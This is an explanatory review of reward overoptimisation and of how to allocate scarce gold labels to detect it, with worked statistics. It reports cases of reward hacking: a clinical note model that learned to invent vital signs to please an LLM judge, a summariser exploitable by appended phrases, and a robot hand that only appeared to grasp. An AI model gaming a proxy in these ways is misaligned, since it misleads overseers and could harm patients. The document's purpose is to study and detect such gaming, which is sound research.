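# Allocating scarce gold labels to detect reward overoptimisation

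## Why gold labels are scarce and what they must detect

When developers train a language model, or filter its outputs, against a score that only approximates what they want, the score and the real quality of the outputs rise together at first. Past some point, the score keeps rising while quality falls. This failure is called reward overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Only a slower and more expensive judgement can detect this decline, and developers can buy few such judgements, so it matters where they use them.

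For example, some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. They want a note that a physician would accept after checking it against the conversation, but that check is slow. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a clinician needs about ten minutes to grade one machine-written summary of a patient's records. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted with the same grading form, took 22 seconds and cost about five cents.

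Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, trained a note-writing model against such a judge. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and Qwen3-8B scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs. Before training, an editing model rewrote the judge's rubric using eight notes with trusted labels. Physicians could not review thousands of notes, so a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for them, rating each note's acceptability from 0 to 1 and counting invented measurements. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

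| Training updates | Original judge's completeness score | Reference quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.860 | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| 128 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |

The rubric gives credit for recorded vital signs, so a note with an invented but plausible pulse and blood pressure earns points that an honest note cannot. The revised judge, which was the actual training target, also scored the trained model's notes above the untrained model's. The size of the damage is uncertain because one of the three runs produced 26 of the 38 badly fabricated notes at 128 updates, but in all three runs quality was lower at the end than at the start.

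### The terms

A gold label is a trusted, expensive judgement of a single output. In this case it is a physician's review. It could also be a full test suite for a computer program or, in an experiment, a large model that stands in for either. The proxy reward is the cheap score that training or selection maximises instead. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while average gold reward falls. A hack is an output that scores well by exploiting the proxy's errors, such as a note with an invented blood pressure, and reward hacking is the production of such outputs.

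Labels called "gold" are not all equally reliable. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of their consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Reliable labels require careful work, which is expensive.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a developer maximises the proxy. In reinforcement learning the model writes outputs, the proxy scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely, over and over. Developers usually add a penalty that holds the model near the base model, which is the model before this training began. If π is the base model, μ a candidate for the trained one and f the proxy reward, training seeks the μ that maximises

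E_μ[f(x)] − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π), where KL(μ ‖ π) = Σ μ(x) log( μ(x) / π(x) ).

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the base model's. Each output sampled from the trained model is some number of times likelier under that model than under the base model, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that number, measured in nats. Identical models are 0 nats apart, and at 1 nat the typical output has become about 2.7 times likelier.

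The constant β controls how strongly training favours outputs the judge scores highly. In the ideal case, as Dandapanthula and colleagues show, the solution multiplies each output's base probability by e^(βf(x)) and rescales. This can make rare outputs common. Suppose 1.6% of the base model's notes are hacks, and the judge scores each of them 0.3 higher than an honest note. At β = 10, the odds of a hack rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and hacks make up about a quarter of what the model writes. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

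Best-of-N selection optimises against the proxy without any training. The developer draws N outputs from a fixed model, scores them all with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact expression for the resulting KL divergence from the original model, log N − (N−1)/N, which comes to 0.6 nats at N = 4, 3.2 at N = 64 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. These values do not carry over to reinforcement learning, which needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain or the same harm.

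### What a label can be asked to show

A developer who buys gold labels may be after any of three findings, and they call for different purchases.

One thing gold labels must detect is drift, where the proxy reward has risen more than the gold reward. Gao and colleagues describe a simple model in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in gold is the gain in proxy times Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, gold is expected to rise half as much as the proxy. Expected gold never falls in this model, however strongly the proxy is optimised, so drift alone is a reason to discount the proxy's gains but not yet a reason to stop optimising.

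Detecting a fall in the gold score requires comparing two points along the optimisation. Such a fall is the finding that gives a developer reason to return to an earlier version. In the clinical experiment, reference quality fell from 0.663 to 0.589 between 32 and 64 updates.

The last thing to detect is whether a rare, severe hack exists at all. Mean quality is a poor guide to this. One of the 64 notes sampled from the untrained model already contained three or more invented vital signs, but the mean of 0.651 did not reveal it. A single label is enough to detect such a hack if it is used on the right output.

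The proxy's own curve shows none of these. Under best-of-N, the average winning score cannot fall as N grows, whatever the winners' actual quality, because the highest of 65 scores is never lower than the highest of the first 64. Under reinforcement learning, the proxy rises because the updates are designed to raise it. The clinical judge's score rose by 0.045 while the notes got worse, and it could have risen by the same amount if they had improved.

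Fresh test prompts do not help either if the same proxy scores them. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, uses this to distinguish the problem from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised model does well on them by the proxy's flawed measure.

A second proxy can give some warning of overoptimisation. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment that split preference data in half and trained a separate scoring model on each part. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the scorer used for training stopped carrying over to the other. But two proxies can miss the same errors. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of LLM judge on pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a planted error, and measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score. The rate was 0.79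 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Neither rewording the prompt nor taking votes made the detection of omissions usable. A model trained to score well with one of these judges could therefore drop facts from its notes, and the other seven would barely detect it.

Good agreement between judge and physician before optimisation also doesn't show that the judge will remain reliable under optimisation. The best judge that Croxford and colleagues tested agreed strongly with clinicians (intraclass correlation 0.818), but on summaries that no one had optimised against it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the usual accuracy figures for scoring models average over ordinary outputs, while selection returns the extreme ones.

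### How many labels a detection takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether mean gold reward has dropped by an amount D between two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The developer buys n labels at each checkpoint. If reward is measured in standard deviations of a single label, each mean has variance 1/n, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(2/n).

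The developer raises an alarm if the observed drop exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which holds false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (a one-sided test, since only a drop matters). For a real drop to clear that bar 80% of the time, it has to sit another 0.842 standard errors above it. So D = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/n), which rearranges to

n = 2 × 2.487² / D² ≈ 12.4 / D².

This is the textbook formula for comparing two means, given, for instance, in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, and used here with a one-sided 5% significance level. These are the labelling times at ten minutes a label.

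| Drop D, in standard deviations | Labels per checkpoint | Labels for both | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 310 | 620 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 1,240 | 2,480 | 413 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many gold labels. The drop in the clinical experiment was large enough to detect with relatively few. If the notes are treated as independent, the published interval around the untrained model's quality implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.17 per note. The eventual fall of 0.088 is therefore about half a standard deviation (D ≈ 0.5), and some 50 notes per checkpoint would usually have been enough to detect it. But by the time quality had fallen that far, a fifth of the notes contained severe fabrications. Detecting a fall a quarter as large would have taken about 800 notes per checkpoint.

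If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the variation in labels that comes from prompt difficulty cancels. With a correlation of ρ between the two labels on a prompt, the required sample shrinks to 12.4 × (1 − ρ) / D². Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the paired and unpaired calculations on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15. Those models were answering questions with right and wrong answers. Labels on free text sampled afresh at each checkpoint may correlate less, which would make the saving smaller.

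The other adjustment increases the number of labels needed. A developer who tests ten checkpoints against a baseline, each at the 5% level, has a good chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests raises the constant from 12.4 to about 23.4, so the developer needs nearly twice as many labels.

A test on means is also nearly useless for detecting a rare hack. If 1% of notes contain a fabrication that lowers their quality by 0.5, the mean falls by 0.005, and by the same formula, detecting that drop takes more than 14,000 labels per checkpoint.

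### Detecting a problem and correcting it

The gold labels discussed so far are used for measurement. Developers also use gold labels to repair the proxy, by retraining a scoring model on them or rewriting a judge's instructions. The clinical experiment did both, but used far more labels for measurement. Dandapanthula and colleagues used eight labels for each rewrite of the rubric, or 48 across the six rewrites in their main comparison. They collected more than 1,200 reference judgements of the resulting notes to find out whether the rewrites had worked.

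Correcting the proxy and detecting overoptimisation require labels on different outputs. A label used for correction is most valuable where the proxy is wrong and training is likely to exploit the error, even if the current model rarely produces such outputs. Labels used to estimate average quality should come from a random sample of the current model's outputs, because selecting outputs that look suspicious biases the average. Labels used for detection are useful only if they inform a decision, such as stopping the run, returning to an earlier checkpoint or collecting more labels.

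The same label should not be used both to choose a fix and to test it. If an editor rewrites a rubric to fit eight notes, its agreement with those notes is no evidence that it works on others. Gui and colleagues guard against this by splitting their labelled data in half. They use one half to look for a defect and pick a limit on N, and the other to check whether the limit helps. Splitting leaves a smaller sample for each step, which matters most when the labelling budget is small.

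### A few careful labels or many rough ones

A physician with enough time could judge almost any clinical note, but the model writes thousands. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) treats the supervision of AI systems as a quantitative problem of this kind, in which the aim is to get more good supervision from a fixed budget. On this view, a developer can choose how long to spend on each output, and can review each one less thoroughly in order to review more of them.

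One study compared ways to split a labelling budget on text-classification tasks, training an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of accurate labels and weak labels generated by a much smaller model. A weak label cost a tenth as much as an accurate one. With a budget worth 64 accurate labels or fewer, it was best to buy only weak labels. Between 256 and 512, a mixture was best, and from 1,024 upwards it was best to buy only accurate labels. Stronger models needed fewer examples, so buying accurate labels became the better choice at smaller budgets.

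Newer work finds cheap labels more competitive because the models that write them have improved. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) reports that human labels beat an equal number of LLM labels by 2.9 to 3.3 points of F1, a standard accuracy measure, and that 7.6 times as many LLM labels cut the gap to 1.1 to 2.3 points. The LLM labels cost less than a dollar in total. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, classifiers trained on 25,000 LLM labels costing $29 outperformed those trained on $316 of human labels in three cases out of four.

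These results are about labels for training, and they transfer badly to detection because of the kind of error rough labels make. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) models each source of labels as having a random error and a systematic one, and the cheap source typically has the larger systematic error. The average of n labels from one source has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, where b is the systematic error and σ is the size of the random error. Buying more labels therefore shrinks only the second term.

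A constant bias would do little harm here, because it cancels when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from another's. But optimisation moves the model towards outputs that the proxy overrates, so the bias of the proxy, and of any labeller that makes similar mistakes, grows during training. In the clinical experiment, the measured change after 128 updates was +0.045 with the original judge and −0.088 with the reference. More scores from the original judge would have made its estimate more precise but would not have removed the bias.

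Rough labels from a different source can take less expert time than full reviews if they are unbiased. Suppose a physician's one-minute skim has no bias but four times the variance of a ten-minute review. Since the required number of labels grows with the variance, skims need four minutes of attention for every ten that full reviews would take. This calculation no longer holds if skims tend to miss a plausible invented pulse, as they well might. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), on the use of LLM annotations in research, is more cautious. It recommends collecting as many expert labels as possible and finds that a random sample of them, used alone, protects strongly against false positives.

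### Three choices

A developer with a limited budget of gold labels has to decide at which levels of optimisation pressure to use them. In the clinical experiment, labels at 32 updates would have shown nothing wrong, and labels only at 128 would have shown the damage but not when it began. Covering more points leaves fewer labels for each. With 600 labels split between two points, the developer can detect a drop of 0.2 standard deviations. If the same labels are split among six points, the drop between any pair has to be about 0.35 to be detected.

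A developer also has to decide when to buy labels during a run. Buying them as training proceeds makes it possible to stop early, or to hold money back until something looks odd, but the labels have to arrive in time to affect the decision. Ten reviewers splitting 620 notes at ten minutes each need more than a working day, and training may continue in the meantime.

The developer must also choose which outputs to label at a given point. A random sample gives an unbiased average, but a targeted one finds hacks sooner if the developer has a sound idea of where they are. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians see only the cases where an automated recalculation differs most from the existing answer, on the grounds that computing time can expand and physicians' hours cannot. Choosing the outputs the model is least sure about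 is riskier. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, classifiers trained on LLM labels made 11 to 39% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2 to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A reviewer who looked only at uncertain cases would therefore have missed a larger share of the errors from the classifiers trained on LLM labels.

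## The experiments that measured the rise and fall of true quality

A developer choosing where along the optimisation to collect gold labels would like to know how soon the gold reward usually peaks and how fast it drops afterwards. Researchers have measured this by optimising a proxy to different degrees and collecting gold judgements at each one. People supplied those judgements in an early, influential experiment, but most later experiments used another model.

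### Human judgements of Reddit summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model was trained to predict which one they would choose. The team then used reinforcement learning to raise the summariser's predicted scores, with a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point. To find out how optimising against the reward model affected summary quality, they trained a series of summarisers against one version of it, each with a different penalty strength. Labellers compared the results with summaries that the original posters had written.

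Under light optimisation the summaries improved. Under heavier optimisation, the rate at which labellers chose them fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. With the same reward model, lowering the penalty weight from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05 increased the summariser's distance from the starting model from 3.8 to 9.4 to 19 nats. One heavily optimised model ended about 250 nats away.

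The reward models had errors that training could exploit. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller of the two final reward models usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end. Quality also peaked and then fell when the team selected summaries by ROUGE, an older score that counts the words shared with a reference summary. That peak came sooner and was much lower than with the reward models.

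The team's largest summariser trained by reinforcement learning had 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the results are dated. The experiment is still valuable because real people judged the outputs. Few groups have repeated it because collecting enough human judgements takes so much work. The training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of labeller hours, and two labellers looking at the same pair agreed only 72% of the time, so each point on the curve requires many comparisons.

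### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues wanted dozens of such curves, precise enough to fit formulas to. Measuring the small differences between neighbouring points with human labels would have been far too expensive. Instead, they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and defined its scores as the truth.

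This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team held out 10% of these comparisons to check accuracy and used the rest to train proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and measured the results with the gold model. They shifted all the scores so that the base model averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the base model's average. These models are also of the GPT-3 generation, and later researchers have taken the method and the formulas from the study.

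The curves are averages over many prompts, so an individual prompt may not follow them. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", at increasing numbers of draws.

| Answers drawn | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A sentence about tornadoes | 0.90 | −0.34 |
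| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A sentence about potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score cannot fall under best-of-n. The gold score fluctuates, and a developer who checked only this prompt would learn almost nothing about the average across prompts.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the curves look simplest against the square root of the KL divergence, which they call d. For best-of-n, the average gold reward is close to

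R(d) = d (a − b d),

and for reinforcement learning it is close to

R(d) = d (a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. Gao and colleagues attribute a to the proxy's ordinary noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute most of b to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

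Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2bd, so

d* = a / (2b), with a gain of a² / (4b).

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b log d − b, so

d* = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b · d*.

The formulas also predict when the gold score falls back to the base model's level. This happens at twice d* under best-of-n, which is four times the peak's KL divergence, and at e times d* under reinforcement learning, which is about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Both curves are flat near the peak. At half the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n has delivered 91% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning 95%.

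The peak is much harder to estimate for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because its location depends exponentially on the ratio a/b. Suppose for illustration that a/b is 3 for both methods. Best-of-n then peaks at 2.25 nats and reinforcement learning at 55. If the true ratio is 10% higher, the best-of-n peak moves only to 2.7 nats, while the reinforcement learning peak nearly doubles to 99.

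Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher, and b changed smoothly enough with proxy size to make the peak predictable. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, having started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

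The KL divergence of best-of-n needs no measurement, because it follows from n alone. Replace each answer's proxy score with its rank u, the fraction of the base model's answers that score lower. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the number of times likelier an answer of rank u has become, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the winners:

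KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n. This gives KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used and Gao and colleagues adopted. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. The result doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, so a proxy that ranked answers by an arbitrary rule would produce the same KL divergence as a perfect one.

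### Testing the formulas beyond the data

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is good evidence for the formula because they could not have tuned it to results they did not yet have. Sixty times as many draws added only about four nats because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

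In a broader test of both methods, they fitted a and b using only the low-KL part of each curve, then compared the extrapolated curve with measurements at higher KL. This test is weaker for reinforcement learning, because they had chosen that formula after experimenting with the full set of curves, partly because it extrapolated well. A variant with log(1 + d) in place of log d avoids the chosen formula's infinite slope at zero, but they rejected it because it extrapolated substantially worse.

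The experiments did not yield a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which the fits underestimated at high KL divergence. If the gold formula holds for a developer's own model and proxy, labels collected at low optimisation pressure give some information about where the gold score peaks, which helps in planning where along the curve to collect more. The developer would have to estimate the formula's constants from their own labels.

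Later best-of-n experiments have found the same rise and fall in gold reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained 44-million-parameter proxies on preferences from a larger gold model, deliberately corrupting a quarter of the labels in some runs. Gold reward often rose and then collapsed. When the proxy disagreed with gold from the outset, it was best not to select at all. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for ordinary best-of-n, and finds that gold reward keeps improving with n if the selection subtracts an estimate of the proxy's uncertainty from each score.

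Khalaf and colleagues also offer a proof that gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. For example, a proxy might rank answers so that the bottom 90% are good, the next 9% bad, the next 0.9% good and the top 0.1% bad. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is then 0.9ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ. This is 0.91 at n = 1, 0.43 at n = 10, 0.54 at n = 100 and 0.37 at n = 1,000, so quality falls, recovers and falls again. The result does hold if gold reward changes direction at most once from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top. This condition seems to fit a proxy that works for ordinary answers and fails at the top of its ranking, but a developer can confirm it only by collecting gold labels at the top of the ranking.

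### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain or harm because the two methods move the model differently. Best-of-n searches close to the base model, and its KL divergence grows with log n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the model the previous update produced, and without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. So if true quality peaked at 5 nats under best-of-n, a developer could not conclude that a reinforcement learning run at 20 nats had passed its own peak.

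KL divergence counts every change in the output distribution, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose a model writes a text with twenty places where two synonyms would serve equally well, and the base model picks each one half the time. If training makes the model always pick the same one, the KL divergence rises by 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats. This is more than best-of-60,000 produces, yet the text is no better or worse. By contrast, if 1.6% of the base model's outputs are hacks and training makes the model write only hacks, the KL divergence rises by only log(1/0.016), or 4.1 nats.

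When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it then reached a higher gold peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human labellers, who judged summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward-model score, although reinforcement learning had moved its models further from their starting point. The proxy score is therefore better than distance from the starting model for comparing methods, provided that both optimise the same proxy.

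### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues tested this by running reinforcement learning with several penalty strengths and plotting gold reward against KL divergence. The gold curves overlapped. A penalised run settled where further gains in proxy reward no longer outweighed the increase in the penalty, and its gold reward there matched that of an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence. In this experiment, a developer could have obtained the same gold reward by dropping the penalty and stopping training sooner.

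At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. A developer comparing the runs by proxy reward would have picked the penalised model and gained no gold reward. In a forum discussion, the paper's first author, writing as leogao, guessed that this happened because penalised runs take many more training steps to reach the same KL divergence. He also said that the result was sensitive to training settings and that he trusted it less than the paper's other findings.

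The penalty weights in the Reddit experiment show that the penalty still determines where a run ends up, which a developer may find convenient. But the penalty doesn't show which end point is right, and it doesn't rule out hacking when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are more common than they would be under a bell curve.

### The same curve without a reward model

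Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation still occurs without a reward model.

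They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset. Plotted against KL divergence, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. The smallest models declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Models with a loose penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, so judging only the finished model would have missed the better version.

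This happens because the comparisons leave much undetermined. If a dataset has two entries for the same prompt, one preferring answer A to answer B and the other preferring B to A, the training objective depends only on the balance between A and B. A model that writes each half the time is optimal, and so is one that nearly always writes a third answer, C, that no labeller has seen, as long as A and B remain equally likely. Real datasets cover a minute share of the possible answers, so training can move a model far towards answers nobody has judged without any sign in the training statistics. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on held-out comparisons had much relation to the win rate.

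Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to these curves, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The measurements therefore support the view that true quality rises and then falls, but they don't settle which of these two formulas describes it, although the formulas give quite different curves after the peak.

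### How the proxy's training data moves the turn

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons behind the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the effect followed no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, supply one. With M training comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

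√( min(log M, K) ).

It rests on the standard result that the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Selecting with K nats of pressure is roughly as powerful as taking the best of e^K draws, which gives a gain of √(2K). The data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of them is relevant to a given prompt, no method can do better than finding the best of about 2pM. The gain cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits.

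To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as gold and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the datasets covered between two and 1,000 prompts. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain each proxy reached at any n.

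For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when the team added noise that flipped a third of the labels. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(log M). Gains from more data clearly come very slowly, but the exact form of the curve is less certain.

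Under the law, the gain stops rising once K exceeds the data limit, but it never falls. To show that the gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues assume an ideal proxy that scores every answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average gold reward then equals average proxy reward, so maximising the proxy cannot lower gold reward. A decline has to come from a trained proxy that falls short of this ideal, for example by scoring unfamiliar answers with too much confidence. The experiments do not establish a decline either, because the fits use only the height of each curve's highest point, and a curve that levels off also has one. The human-judged curve and the Gao curves remain better evidence of an actual fall.

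The law can help locate the turn. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM), since less pressure wastes the data and more risks overoptimisation. Under that rule, ten times as many comparisons move the turn by log 10, or 2.3 nats, which under best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. The gain they can guarantee is lower and depends on √M, which would halve the shift. Nobody has measured p, a theoretical convenience, so the law predicts how far the turn will shift but not where it starts. A developer who has already located the turn with gold labels can use the law to guess where to look after retraining the proxy on more data. The shift in nats applies to the two methods in the experiment, best-of-n and idealised reweighting of a fixed model's outputs. Actual reinforcement learning, which the team left for future work, uses more KL divergence to reach the same point.

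### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

Every experiment since the one on Reddit summaries has used another model's judgements as "gold". A falling curve then shows that the proxy has diverged from that model. If the gold model is wrong about what people want, the experiment cannot detect its errors, because they count as correct by definition.

On the riddle about holes and water, best-of-10 found the correct answer, a sponge, while best-of-30,000 chose the sentence about potholes. The gold model scored the sponge answer 0.48 and the potholes sentence 0.55, so by the experiment's standard the extra draws improved the answer.

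Gao and colleagues state that their setup omits this source of overoptimisation. In the forum discussion, leogao distinguished three gaps: between the data a reward model trained on and the outputs it later scores, between the data and what the reward model learned from it, and between the data and what people intended. The synthetic experiments capture only the first two, and he thought it plausible that most of the difficulty in specifying a good training objective lies in the third.

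Human labels alone do not close that third gap. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand, trained on human judgements, that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers closely because an earlier summarisation project had produced summaries that its labellers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor.

A model that stands in for people may also share the proxy's mistakes. The gold model and the proxies in the Gao experiments were all built on the same GPT-3 design, and the paper lists the correlation between reward models as a reason why its results might not transfer. If both models overrate long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will raise both scores, and the measured peak will come after readers have started to find the answers worse. The experiments cannot show how large this delay is. A developer who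 uses a strong model for gold labels therefore still needs some labels from people, especially for outputs that both models score highly, where a shared mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

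## Placing labels along the curve, a worked calculation

If the gold reward rises and then falls along a smooth curve, some points on it are more worth labelling than others. Choosing where to take a limited number of measurements, so as to estimate some quantity from a formula with unknown constants as accurately as possible, is called optimal experimental design. The best places to measure depend heavily on the quantity. *Bayesian Experimental Design*, a standard review by Chaloner and Verdinelli, describes an experiment in which researchers gave horses a drug and drew blood 18 times over two days, at times spaced roughly evenly on a log scale. The drug's concentration rises to a peak and then declines. With this schedule, the variance of the estimated peak time was only 1.3 times the lowest possible, but the variance of the estimated total exposure to the drug was 3.2 times the lowest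 possible.

Gold reward under best-of-n has a similar shape, so the same method applies. The calculation below is an original illustration, not taken from a published experiment, and its constants are chosen for convenience.

### The curve as a regression

The best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(a − bd), expands to a·d − b·d². Fitting it is a quadratic regression with two unknown constants and no intercept, because R is the gain over the base model and must be zero when d is zero. This example uses a = 1 and b = 0.4, and assumes that gold labels vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 1, which covers both differences between outputs and the labeller's inconsistency.

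| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn, n | Average gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.27 | 2 to 3 | 0.41 |
| 1.25 (the peak) | 1.56 | about 12 | 0.625 |
| 1.875 | 3.5 | about 90 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 0 |

Suppose the developer can label at any pressure up to a limit D and wants to estimate a and b together. Labels near d = 0 are wasted, because the gain there is close to zero whatever the constants are. Labels at D alone cannot separate a from b. With half the labels at some level x and half at D, the area of the joint uncertainty region for the two constants is proportional to

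1 / (x · D · (D − x)),

which is smallest at x = D/2. The best plan therefore puts half the labels at D/2 and half at D. Statisticians call a plan that minimises this area D-optimal, and Huang, Chang and Wong (1995), in *D-optimal designs for polynomial regression without an intercept*, work out such plans for curves of this family.

### Locating the peak without passing it

A developer usually cares less about a and b than about the peak, d* = a/(2b). Statisticians have long studied how to estimate the turning point of a quadratic, for example in Fedorov and Müller's *Another View on Optimal Design for Estimating the Point of Extremum* (1997). To a first approximation, the error in the estimated peak is the error in the estimated slope at the true peak divided by 2b (0.8 here), so the labels that best measure that slope also best locate the peak.

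*A note on optimal designs for estimating the slope* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2020) solves this for polynomials with no intercept. For a quadratic, if the point of interest lies beyond half the permitted range, all the labels should go at two levels, (√2 − 1)D and D. If the developer won't sample past the peak, D equals d*, and the paper's formula puts 60% of the labels at 0.41D and 40% at D. With 1,000 labels, the developer can locate the peak at 1.25 with a standard error of 0.22. The actual errors are somewhat larger and skewed towards late peaks, because this plan leaves b uncertain by about 0.12.

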